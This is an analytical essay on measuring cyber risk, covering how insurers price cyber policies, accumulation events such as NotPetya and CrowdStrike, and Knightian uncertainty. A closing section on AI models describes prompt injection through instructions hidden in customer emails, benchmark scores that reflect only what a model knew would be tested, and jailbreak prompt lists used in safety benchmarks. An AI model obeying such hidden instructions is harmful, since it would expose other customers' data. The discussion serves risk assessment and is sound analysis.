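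The argument works for some cyber losses but not others. Knowing how insurers set their prices and which losses they agree to cover helps distinguish the two.

### How an insurer sets a price

If the haulage company applies for a policy, the insurer will first send it a questionnaire. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied documents that insurers filed with US state regulators between 2007 and 2017, including questionnaires that covered topics such as the data a firm holds, its past incidents, its security budget and who has access to its systems. Insurers may also scan an applicant's systems from outside. Tom Draper of the underwriting agency Coalition told Dyson that if attackers use advanced scanning to find flaws, insurers need to do the same when they choose their customers.

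The insurer then applies a formula, which in the simplest cases multiplies a frequency by an average loss and adds a margin. One insurer in the filings assumed that 0.2% of its customers would suffer a computer attack each year at an average cost of $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60 per customer. It set aside 35% of the premium as profit, so it charged every customer $153, regardless of how good their defences were.

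To price cover for larger firms, insurers usually start with a base rate that depends on the firm's revenue and multiply it by a series of factors. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, extracted the formulas of 26 insurers from filings in California. Under one of them, a retailer with a revenue of $50 million would start at $5,225 a year for $1 million of cover. If the retailer agreed to pay the first $25,000 of any loss itself, the insurer would multiply the price by 0.95, giving $4,964. The underwriter, the employee who assesses the application, chooses many of the other factors, often from a range of 0.75 to 1.25. If one underwriter chose 0.75 for three of these factors and another chose 1.25 for all three, the second would quote 4.6 times as much as the first.

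The base rates were often guesses. One insurer told regulators that it had developed its rates by analysing those of its main competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues translate as "We're using someone else's guess." Another took its loss trend from a different kind of insurance. Even so, Woods and colleagues found that base prices for cyber liability cover, which pays for claims by others against the insured firm, ranged from $1,196 to $21,084. Differences in what the policies covered explain some of that gap.

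Insurers now have much more data. *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) reports that US insurers sold about 340,000 standalone cyber policies in 2022, and that the number of claims was 4.6% of the number of policies. That is more than 15,000 claims in one year, while the haulage company's analyst had only eleven attacks to study. It is enough for insurers to estimate the overall frequency of claims precisely and to look for defences associated with fewer claims, as Marsh and Coalition have done. This is good evidence that cyber risk mainly needs better records, at least for common losses across many firms.

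### What the insurer does not need to know

Questionnaires, scans and claims data help an insurer estimate risk. Some policy terms only reduce what the insurer might have to pay. The limit caps the payout, the deductible is the amount the customer pays first, and exclusions remove some losses completely. Romanosky and colleagues found that policies commonly excluded acts of war or terrorism. Böhme, Laube and Riek's *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* adds that most policies exclude damage to a firm's reputation and falls in its share price, which are very hard to measure.

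A limit can make the tail almost irrelevant to the price. Suppose the haulage company buys a policy with a $2 million limit and no deductible. With the two lognormal curves from the FAIR example, the results are:

| Average per successful attack | Sigma 1 | Sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $1.65 million | $7.4 million |
| Paid by the insurer | $1.11 million | $1.09 million |
| Left with the company | $0.53 million | $6.3 million |

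The insurer pays almost the same on average in both cases, so it can set a good price without knowing sigma. The company still needs to know sigma to decide whether $2 million of cover is enough, and it cannot work out sigma from the insurer's price.

Prices for higher limits should reveal more about the tail. In the formula that set the retailer's price, raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million adds 13.2% of the price of the first million, and raising it to $3 million adds another 11.3%. The third million therefore costs 86% as much as the second. If losses followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the third million should cost only about half as much as the second. The insurer may have believed in a much heavier tail, or it may have charged extra because it did not know how heavy the tail was, and the price could be the same in both cases.

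Woods and colleagues nevertheless tried to work backwards from prices to expected losses. They looked for the loss curves that best matched 6,828 prices at different limits and deductibles. No single type of curve was best for every insurer. After combining the results, they estimated that a retailer with $50 million in revenue has a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. They recommend comparing this figure with other estimates, because insurers make mistakes and sometimes charge too little on purpose, for example to collect claims data. Checking whether the losses implied by insurers' prices are right would require data on actual losses.

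### When many customers claim at once

A limit caps the loss on each policy, but an insurer can still go bankrupt if thousands of customers claim in the same year. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Losses are correlated within a firm when, for example, a gang that breaks into the haulage company's booking server also encrypts its accounts and backups. This kind of correlation influences whether the firm wants insurance. Losses are correlated between firms when, for example, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) infects thousands of companies that use the same version of Windows. This influences what the insurer has to charge. The first kind can occur without the second, since a dishonest employee may damage many of one firm's systems but is unlikely to affect other firms.

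Correlation between firms creates accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes losses to many insured parties at once. Suppose an insurer has n equal policies, the yearly payout on each has variance s², and every pair of payouts has correlation r. The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, plus a covariance of r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies:

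n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s² = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 10,000 policies and an r of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 101. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is about ten times what it would be if losses were independent.

If each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the results are:

| Policies | Expected total claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.01 |
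|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |

Insurers normally reduce their risk relative to expected claims by selling more policies. If losses were independent, selling a hundred times as many policies would cut the standard deviation from 10% of expected claims to 1%. With a correlation of 0.01 between losses, the standard deviation would be about 100% of expected claims both before and after the increase.

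A correlation this small would be hard to notice, because claims would look independent until an event that affects many customers at once. Suppose 0.86% of customers claim in an ordinary year and 8% claim in a year with a shared event, which happens once every fifty years on average. Over the long run, 1% of customers claim each year and the correlation is about 0.01. The insurer with 10,000 policies pays about $86 million in an ordinary year and $800 million in a year with a shared event.

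### How losses spread from one firm to many

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. The code, called NotPetya, spread through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The US and other governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, so some of Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for warlike acts and refused to pay. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply, and the parties settled in early 2024.

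The insurers had not charged for an attack like NotPetya because they thought their policies excluded it. Lloyd's of London later required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Clearer exclusions make an insurer's losses easier to predict by leaving some of the largest losses with customers. They also create a new uncertainty, because someone has to decide whether a state was behind an attack.

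Losses can also spread without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Insurers encourage customers to install security software, but a product that makes each customer safer can also make their losses more correlated if thousands of them use it.

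In 2025, attacks on British companies spread losses in other ways. Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, cites estimates from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the size of major cyber events. The centre treated coordinated attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods as a single event that cost between £270 million and £440 million. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks from 1 September and cost about £1.9 billion, the most of any cyber event in British history. Many of the carmaker's smaller suppliers lost money because they could not sell it parts, even though nobody had attacked them.

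If insurers had paid the whole £1.9 billion (about $2.6 billion), the payout would have used up around 17% of the year's worldwide cyber premiums. But Dyson reports that the major incidents of 2025 did not raise prices, partly because some victims had too little insurance or none. The most expensive cyber event in British history was therefore only a weak test of insurers' prices. The next such event may be a stronger test, because insurers have since created products that cover small suppliers for lost profits in such cases. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that this kind of cover increases accumulation risk.

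### Catastrophe models

An insurer that has never had a shared event cannot learn much about such events from its own claims. It can instead buy a catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of years of events such as cloud outages and mass ransomware attacks. For each event, the model calculates which policyholders would suffer losses and adds up the payouts. This produces a loss exceedance curve like the one in FAIR, but for all the insurer's policies together.

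The vendors disagree about that curve. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared models from CyberCube, Guidewire and Moody's RMS in 2023, using data on 1.8 million policies. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*, estimates of the loss that insurers should expect once in 50 years ranged from $5 billion to $25 billion. For a loss expected once in 200 years, the range was $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion.

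The range for the rarer loss is narrower, but the two ranges overlap. One model implies that losses above $20 billion will happen at least once in 50 years on average, while another implies at most once in 200 years, so the vendors disagree about the frequency by a factor of at least four. A loss of that size would exceed all the cyber premiums that insurers collected in 2025.

It is unclear whether the models' results are converging. RMS (2019), one of the vendors, reported after the first public comparison that there was no consensus on extreme events. By 2023, Guy Carpenter thought the results were gradually converging as more data became available (Carrier Management, 2023). But a year later, after all three vendors had updated their models, Singh (2024) reported that the models' views of risk were not necessarily converging. Even if the models did converge, that would be weak evidence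 that they are accurate, because vendors who calibrate their models to the same few events could all make the same mistake.

The 2024 update, Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens*, adds that a firm's industry and country matter less for the largest losses, because the affected firms are highly correlated. An insurer's information about individual customers is therefore less useful for estimating the losses most likely to bankrupt it.

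### Profits and falling prices

Cyber insurance remains profitable. The average US insurer's claims and related legal costs on standalone policies were between 27% and 55% of premiums in every year from 2015 to 2022, according to Eling and colleagues. S&P Global Ratings still considers the business broadly profitable in 2026, and attributes this partly to insurers enforcing security requirements and dropping or repricing customers with bad records. This suggests insurers can, to some extent, tell better risks from worse ones.

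Insurers can also quickly correct mistakes that show up in ordinary claims. As ransomware spread, the average share of premiums spent on claims and legal costs rose from 27% in 2019 to 55% in 2021. Insurers raised prices sharply, and the share fell to 42% in 2022. Most policies last a year, so insurers do not have to predict what attackers will do in five years.

But high prices also leave insurers a lot of room for error. Between 2015 and 2022, the typical US insurer collected $2.29 in premiums for every dollar of losses on standalone cyber policies, compared with $1.09 for similar liability insurance. An insurer with a margin that large could underestimate its average claims by half and still cover them. Eling and colleagues attribute the high prices to how much cyber losses vary. The profits could therefore be what insurers earn for taking on a risk they cannot measure well, rather than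 a sign that they measure it well.

That margin is now shrinking. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports a fourth consecutive year of falling rates, and Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026) puts the declines at 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Insurance Times (2026) cites figures from the broker Lockton in which premiums fell by 11% in 2025 while incidents rose by 20%. Dyson's sources mostly attribute the falling prices to competition for new customers. They say prices are still adequate, although the number and cost of claims are rising. S&P Global Ratings thinks insurers will probably raise prices gradually, but also finds it plausible that they will keep charging too little and then lose money for several years.

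Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, take on much of the accumulation risk and have plenty of capacity. Investors take on very little of it. They can buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. In 2026, insurers and reinsurers had issued only one new cyber bond by mid-July, for $35 million. S&P Global Ratings says investors are wary of the uncertain tail, but it mainly attributes the market's small size to cheap reinsurance. The small bond market is therefore only weak evidence that nobody can price the tail.

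Several good years are also weak evidence that the price is right, as the example of the insurer with 10,000 policies shows. Suppose it collects $120 million a year in premiums and has no other costs. In an ordinary year it pays $86 million in claims and keeps $34 million. If a shared event happens once every 50 years, the insurer's claims average about $100 million a year, so the price is high enough. If one happens every 20 years, claims average about $122 million a year, so the insurer will lose money in the long run.

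The chance of ten years without a shared event is 82% in the first case and 60% in the second. If the managers initially think the two cases are equally likely, ten profitable years should raise their confidence in the price only from 50% to 58%. When a shared event happens, it will cost the insurer $680 million more than it collects that year, or about twenty years of ordinary profits.

Böhme and colleagues report that insurers received few cyber claims in the 1990s and took this as a sign that risk was accumulating. Reinsurers feared a "cyber hurricane" and stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s.

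## Would better measurement solve the problem?

Insurers can price the cyber losses that many of their customers suffer every year, but they disagree widely about events that might happen once in fifty years. The haulage company's managers have to choose their defences before anyone settles that disagreement. Advocates of quantification think rough numbers are already good enough for such choices. Some researchers would rather find out which defences work. Sceptics doubt that much of the risk can be quantified.

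### The case for rough numbers

Hubbard and Seiersen argue that managers should compare a rough number with what they would otherwise use, usually intuition or a coloured grid, rather than with a perfect number. *Cyber threat*, which draws on interviews with 16 senior practitioners at financial and advisory companies, reports that most organisations still rely on qualitative methods.

In the second part of its series on guessing, the FAIR Institute argues that nobody can avoid measurement. A company can't afford every defence, so it has to choose, and choosing requires comparisons. Someone who rates a weakness "medium" has measured it crudely, because she has ruled out "high" and "low". She has also relied on a model of how attacks cause losses and on data about past attacks, but both are in her head, where her colleagues can't check them. A shortage of data is therefore as much a problem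 for her as for an analyst who uses FAIR.

Jack Jones, who created FAIR, urged banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, according to the Risk.net article *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says*. If the true rate of successful attacks is 0.2 a year, an estimate of between 0.05 and 0.5 is accurate because the range includes the true rate, whereas an estimate of 0.412 is more precise but wrong.

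This is a good argument against colours, but it doesn't show that FAIR's ranges usually contain the true losses. Managers may also trust a dollar figure more than a colour based on the same guess. Verendel, in *Some Problems in Quantified Security* (2010), cites experiments in which people handled quantitative information irrationally, and concludes that this could distort security decisions. He reached that conclusion from theory and numerical examples, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how often managers make such mistakes.

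Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, worried in the *Harvard Business Review* that financial models could give an "overly rosy view" of risk by missing rare disasters. Jones's company, RiskLens, replied in *Cyber Risk Quantification Too "Rosy"?* that it simulates 50,000 years and can report losses expected less than once a century. But its loss records go back only to 2005, so those figures depend heavily on the curve the analyst chose. RiskLens makes a better defence when it says that its clients are much more interested in the more probable risks, which matter for their daily decisions. Many of those decisions do not depend on the risk of rare disasters.

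### When a rough number is good enough

Consider again the security product that halves the frequency of successful attacks on the haulage company, from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. With the two mean losses per attack from the FAIR example, its yearly benefit is:

| | Mean loss of $1.65 million | Mean loss of $7.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $165,000 | $740,000 |
| Net benefit at a price of $100,000 | $65,000 | $640,000 |
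| Net benefit at a price of $400,000 | −$235,000 | $340,000 |

At $400,000, unlike at $100,000, the managers need to know which mean is right.

Hubbard recommends calculating what such knowledge is worth before paying for it. Suppose the managers think the two means are equally likely. The product then avoids losses of $452,500 a year on average, so if it costs $400,000 they should buy it and expect to gain $52,500. If they could learn the true mean first, they would buy the product only if the mean was $7.4 million. They would gain $340,000 in that case and nothing in the other, which averages $170,000. Knowing the mean is therefore worth up to $117,500 a year, the difference between $170,000 and $52,500. If the product costs $100,000, the same knowledge is worth nothing, because they would buy the product whichever mean was true.

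The answer also depends on who bears the losses. If the owners can lose no more than the $20 million their company is worth, the product saves them about $164,000 or $362,000 a year, depending on the curve, so paying $400,000 isn't justified in either case. The two curves led to different answers only because of losses that would fall on customers and lenders. But these savings are averages, which don't account for the owners' fear of bankruptcy. With the heavier tail, the product lowers the yearly chance of losing more than $10 million from 2.5% to about 1.2%, and some owners would pay extra for that.

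All of this assumes that the product halves successful attacks. At $100,000, it has to prevent at least 30% of them to pay for itself if the mean loss is $1.65 million, or 7% if the mean is $7.4 million. If it prevented only 20%, the decision would no longer be easy, because it would depend on which mean is right.

### Finding out what works

Woods and Böhme think researchers should concentrate on this part of the calculation. They write that focusing on harms alone "breeds fatalism", and that their causal model is most useful for evaluating security measures. With a better count of ransomware losses, the haulage company would know how worried to be, but not whether the product works.

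Such research looks feasible for common attacks. A trial of a product that halves successful attacks needs about 800 companies in each group, and insurers have many more customers than that. If an insurer gave the product to 10,000 randomly chosen customers and compared them with 10,000 others, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in successful attacks of about a sixth. That would be precise enough to settle many purchasing decisions, although the trial could not show what attackers would do if every company adopted the product. It would also record too few very large losses to show whether the product prevents them.

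Researchers have often not checked whether their methods for quantifying security work. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel classified much of the research on quantifying security between 1981 and 2008 by criteria that included its assumptions and validation methods. He found it unclear whether most of the methods worked. Researchers had borrowed techniques and assumptions from economics, reliability engineering and other fields, often without good evidence that the assumptions held for systems in real use.

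Verendel called quantified security a weak hypothesis because researchers had not tested the methods against enough data. This does not imply that security is unmeasurable, and it supports Woods and Böhme's programme at least as much as it supports the sceptics. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), a reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that Verendel's hypothesis, that numbers can correctly represent security, was too broad. Numbers cannot correctly represent a person's health either, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it, such as blood pressure.

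EPSS has since passed the kind of test Verendel wanted, but estimates of one company's losses still have little such evidence behind them.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

More testing will not help if the next event is unlike anything in the records. The economist Frank Knight described this problem in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem* (van den Berg, 2026) explains the three situations Knight distinguished. In the first, such as rolling a fair die, the possible outcomes are known and anyone can calculate their chances in advance. In the second, such as commuting, people can't calculate travel times this way, but they can estimate them by recording many similar journeys. In the third, which later writers named Knightian uncertainty, there is no group of similar cases from which to estimate a frequency. Security specialists have long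 wondered whether their field belongs in the third, as in the TaoSecurity blog post *Is Digital Security "Risk" a Knightian Uncertainty?* (2007).

Van den Berg places events on a scale of how predictable they are. An event is easier to predict if it has few causes, if there are plenty of good data, if engineers can simulate it and if nobody is causing it deliberately. Threats can move along the scale. Email spam was hard to handle in the 1990s, but it became easier because its volume gave internet providers a lot of data and spammers changed their methods too slowly to stay ahead of the filters. She thinks this doesn't work for most other cyber threats because they are too rare, they change too quickly or organisations share too little information about them. Requiring companies to report more would fix only the lack of shared information.

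Her scale sometimes confuses predicting a single event with estimating how often such events happen. She counts earthquakes among the events that nobody can calculate, because nobody can say when or where the next one will strike. But an insurer needs the yearly chance of an earthquake in a given region rather than its date, and geologists can estimate that chance from past earthquakes. She also borrows the example of a tourist killed by a falling coconut. No one could have foreseen his death, but a hospital could count such deaths over many years, so rarity alone does not make an event Knightian. A better example of a Knightian event is an attack on the haulage company by a state that has never attacked a transport firm, because it is unclear which past events resemble it.

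Sometimes nobody has thought of the event at all. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list names for this from several fields, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics, and "bolts from the blue" in management research. Simpson's *Into the Unknown* (2024) argues that much of cyber risk involves Knightian uncertainty or unawareness. The haulage company knows about ransomware even if it can't estimate how likely an attack is. But before July 2024, its managers may never have considered that a faulty update to their security software could crash every computer they owned.

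### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians regard a probability as a degree of belief, so they think people can assign one to any event they can describe. Suppose the haulage company's analyst can choose between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the company suffers a successful attack this year. The other pays $1,000 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, ten of them red. If she prefers the second bet, she thinks an attack is less than 10% likely. If she would be equally happy with either bet when only five of the 100 balls were red, her probability of an attack is 5%.

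She doesn't need any records to do this, and she still has to make the decision if she refuses to give a probability. If the company turns down the $400,000 product, it acts as if the product is worth less than that. Bayesians also argue that people whose probabilities are inconsistent can accept bets that are certain to lose them money overall. For example, someone who thinks an attack is 60% likely and no attack is 50% likely would pay up to $600 for a bet that pays $1,000 if there is an attack, and up to $500 for a bet that pays $1,000 if there isn't. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they would pay $1,100 to receive $1,000.

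People can still state probabilities under Knightian uncertainty, so the dispute is about how much to trust a probability when little evidence supports it. Suppose two analysts both put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 5.5%. One relies on eleven attacks in 200 company-years, while the other is guessing and gives her guess about as much weight as ten company-years of data. Then ten more companies each report on a single year, and two of them suffered successful attacks. The first analyst should raise her estimate to 6.2%, and the second should raise hers to almost 13%.

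Bayesians can record how well supported a probability is by specifying how far new evidence should move it. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give the initial guess, and how much to discount past records because attackers may have changed.

A poorly supported probability matters most when a decision is close. At $400,000, the security product is worth buying if there is at least a 41% chance that the higher mean loss is the true one. The managers put that chance at 50% because they had no reason to favour either mean. A colleague who knows no more than they do might put it at 30% and not buy the product. Both views obey the rules of probability, which can keep each person's decisions consistent but can't make two people agree when there is little evidence.

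### Outcomes nobody has listed

The choice between bets works only for events that someone has thought to ask about. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a careful analyst adds "something else" to her list. She can estimate how often it will happen from past incidents. If four of the last forty incidents at haulage companies were of a kind nobody had listed beforehand, she might expect about one in ten future incidents to be a surprise too.

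She has much less information for estimating the cost. If "something else" happens once every fifty years and costs $1.65 million, it adds only $33,000 to the expected annual loss. If it costs $50 million, it adds $1 million, about three times the expected annual loss from ransomware under the lighter curve. Decision theorists call the underlying difficulty the small worlds problem, meaning that a theory that works for a complete list of outcomes may not work when nobody can complete the list.

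*Potential surprise theory as a theoretical and practical cornerstone of risk analysis* (Derbyshire, 2026) recommends the economist George Shackle's alternative to probability, which rates each outcome by how surprised people would be if it happened. The ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the analyst can add a new outcome without lowering the others, and she doesn't need to reserve a share for outcomes she hasn't thought of. But she cannot multiply a surprise rating by a dollar loss to get an average loss, so the managers could not use the ratings alone to decide whether to pay $400,000.

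### Defences that nobody removes

Martijn Dekker, head of information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, thinks this uncertainty does more damage each year. In his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, *Uncertainty in Security* (Dekker, 2025), he introduced the term "cyber senescence" for the ageing of defences as unnecessary measures accumulate. Executives are easily convinced that another measure will help against a new threat, especially now that EU rules can make them personally liable for failures, but are much harder to convince that an old measure is safe to remove. Dekker compares this to ageing in the octopus, whose body breaks down after a few years because evolution favoured genes that help it early in life and harm it later.

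Old security measures also make systems more complex, and the measures themselves can fail. Dekker points to the CrowdStrike crash and to a 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, which began with a faulty update to a system for managing bots. Both cases show that security tools can cause large losses, but not that most companies have too many of them. Dekker gives no data on how many are unnecessary.

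Dekker's argument relies on Herley's but goes further. He claims that if someone proposes removing a security measure, nobody can refute the objection that the system would become less secure. But that objection compares the system with and without the measure, and Herley accepts that researchers can test such comparisons. For example, a group of companies could stop requiring frequent password changes at half of its offices, chosen at random, and count the stolen accounts in each half.

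Dekker also appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it. He asks how anyone could reduce human reasoning to calculation if even mathematics has such limits. But Gödel's theorem concerns proofs, and a manager choosing between two products needs only a reasonable estimate.

Dekker is less hostile to measurement than these arguments suggest. He accepts that risk management can work over short periods in isolated, well-defined environments. He also welcomes EU rules that require hacker tests and the sharing of security information, because both reduce uncertainty, which is what Hubbard means by measurement. His 2023 paper with Lampis Alevizos, *A threat-intelligence driven methodology to incorporate uncertainty in cyber risk*, proposes using information about attackers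 to improve risk analysis.

### Deciding without a probability

An analyst who distrusts probabilities could give the managers only a range, such as "the product will save between $165,000 and $740,000 a year". If the product costs $400,000, the managers still need a rule for choosing, and a common one is to minimise the largest possible regret. Buying the product would waste at most $235,000, while not buying it would forgo a benefit of up to $340,000, so under this rule they should buy. But if the analyst had put the top of the range at $600,000, not buying would forgo at most $200,000, and they should not buy. The decision therefore depends on which values the analyst judged too unlikely to include, even though she gave no probabilities.

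Scenario planning depends less on such judgements. Van den Berg describes an exercise in which staff imagine an internet outage at their headquarters and check whether the entry gates would open, whether the phones would work and who would be allowed to make decisions. The company can then install manual overrides, buy satellite phones and practise. She acknowledges that real events rarely match the scenarios people practise, but a manual override for the gates is just as useful in a fire. If the haulage company printed the next day's lorry schedules every evening, it could keep working after a ransomware attack, a faulty update or an event that nobody had imagined. Such preparations help more with unlisted outcomes than adding another line to a simulation would.

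Decisions about larger investments in resilience again require an estimate of losses. Suppose good backups cost $100,000 a year and reduce every loss by 40%. They pay for themselves on average if the company's expected annual loss is above $250,000, so a manager who buys them for that reason believes it is, even if she has never written down a figure. She does not need a precise figure in this case, because the two FAIR curves put the expected annual loss at $330,000 and $1.48 million, both above the threshold. If the backups cost $300,000, the threshold would rise to $750,000, and the decision would again depend on which curve is right.

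Better design can remove some threats without anyone counting them. Van den Berg cites principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, including keeping designs as simple as possible, because every extra feature may add a weakness. If the haulage company stopped its booking server from accepting connections from the internet, the flaw in its remote-access software would matter much less, however many gangs were interested. But staff would find it harder to work from home, and the managers would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth it.

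Regulators and customers can instead ask for evidence that a company follows good practice (assurance of process). They might check that it installs updates within a week and regularly tests whether it can restore its backups. An inspector can verify both without estimating the chance of an attack. But somebody still has to choose the practices, and by Dekker's own argument, lists of them tend to grow. To shorten a list safely, a regulator would need to know which practices reduce losses, which requires the kind of research Woods and Böhme recommend.

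The FAIR Institute's objection therefore applies to most of the alternatives, because they also rely on estimates, which are harder to check when they are unstated. But some alternatives depend on estimates less than others. Printing the lorry schedules makes sense at almost any plausible rate of attacks, whereas the case for buying the $400,000 product depends on what the rate is.

There is also little evidence on how the approaches compare in practice. In *Dealing with uncertainty in cyberspace* (2024), van den Berg writes that combining risk management with resilience may help, but that researchers cannot establish which strategies work best under which conditions because they lack an overview of which ones are in use. *Cyber threat* recommends using qualitative and quantitative methods together, and calls for in-depth comparisons of the two. Verendel's criticism that methods lack validation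 applies to the sceptics' methods too.

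## What does a test of an AI model measure?

Suppose the haulage company starts using an AI model to read customers' emails and change their bookings. AI could then add to the company's losses in three ways.

An attacker could target the model itself, for example by hiding instructions in an email to make it reveal another customer's deliveries. All four difficulties of cyber risk apply. The company cannot directly observe how well the model resists such attacks, and it has no long record of what they cost. If one wording fails, attackers will try another, and a trick that works on this model may work at every other company that uses it. At a meeting described in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST said that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that developers put around a model) can withstand every malicious prompt.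 He concluded that companies have to keep updating their guardrails and prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. He sees the goal as making new exploits difficult and expensive to find.

Attackers could also use their own model to find flaws in the company's software or write convincing emails to its staff. The company can't test that model, because it doesn't know which one the attackers use. The model's developer can test it, but the results won't show how many attackers will use it or whom they will target. Past attack rates may also become a worse guide to future ones if models make new exploits cheaper to develop. Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the security community OWASP, told the same meeting that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos find weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, which shifts the balance towards attackers.

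A model could also cause harm without an attacker, for example by misreading an email and cancelling a week of deliveries. Attackers adapt to defences but these mistakes don't, so their past frequency is a better guide to their future frequency, at least until the developer updates the model. But the most costly mistakes may be rare, and thousands of companies that use the same model could suffer the same one on the same day, as CrowdStrike's customers did after its faulty update.

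Engineers assess these risks in different ways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines security as protecting a system from its environment, especially from attackers, and safety as protecting people, property and nature from the system. By these definitions, the hidden instructions are a security problem and the cancelled deliveries are a safety problem. A model that helps a gang write malicious software creates a security problem for the gang's victims, but for the model's developer it is mainly a safety problem, because the model may be working as designed.

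Khlaaf complains that AI developers blur this distinction when they borrow the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. A customer who hears that a developer has red-teamed its model may wrongly conclude that the model can withstand an attack.

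Models are easier to experiment on than companies, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model, give half of them an extra safeguard and compare the results. The trial of a security product needed 1,600 haulage companies for a year, but 1,600 copies of a model might finish a short test in an afternoon. Using identical copies removes differences between test subjects, but the test still differs from real use. A tester who gives a model the same prompt 10,000 times learns very precisely how it responds to that prompt, but almost nothing about how it responds to others.

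### What a benchmark leaves out

Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Their designers usually want to learn about a broader property, such as safety. Like a company's security, that property is a latent variable, so a benchmark is useful only if it has construct validity.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives examples of how validity can fail. The paper examines two benchmarks in which a model writes a program and the testers check whether it works and is secure. One of them, BaxBench, covers 13 types of weakness but runs only one to four security tests per scenario, so a program gets no credit for protecting against any other weakness. In one scenario, the researchers gave the model 41 security requirements, but these left out a weakness that the benchmark tested. The program failed that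 test, just as it did without any requirements. When the researchers reminded the model of the weakness by name, the program passed. A high score may therefore mean only that the model knew what would be in the test.

Some of the tests of whether the programs worked used values that broke security requirements. When the researchers replaced these with values from cited sources, the measured effect of giving the model requirements went from negative to positive in one web framework and from negative to zero in another. The correction favours the method the paper evaluates, so an independent check would be useful. But if the correction is right, the choice of test values determined whether giving the model requirements appeared to help or harm.

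### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for problems like these across the field. They searched preprints and the papers of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for titles or abstracts that contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They analysed the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

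This is a reasonable way to find out what designers do, but the sample is not random, and Yu and colleagues say their exact counts are only indicative. They also define safety to include fairness and privacy, so their percentages may not apply to tests for dangerous abilities in particular.

They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only predefined risks that researchers already understand, for example with a fixed list of prompts known to get past guardrails. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, and 5 cover problems that machine learning researchers have documented but rarely treat as safety issues. Only 2 look for risks that nobody had anticipated. Fixed lists let researchers give two models the same test and repeat it a year later. But developers can train their models on a published list, and attackers can use prompts that are not on it.

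In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of tests that a model passes. On these benchmarks, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time gets the same score whether those answers are insults or instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with support such as earlier research or an industry standard. The levels in the other 22 have much the same problem as the numbered levels in a risk matrix.

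A pass rate is also not the probability of harm in real use, which depends on what users ask for. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, their figures give:

| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
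|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of about nine, but the estimated number of failures differs by a factor of about a thousand. The last column is more useful to a developer who wants to reduce how often users see harmful answers, although it doesn't measure how bad each answer is.

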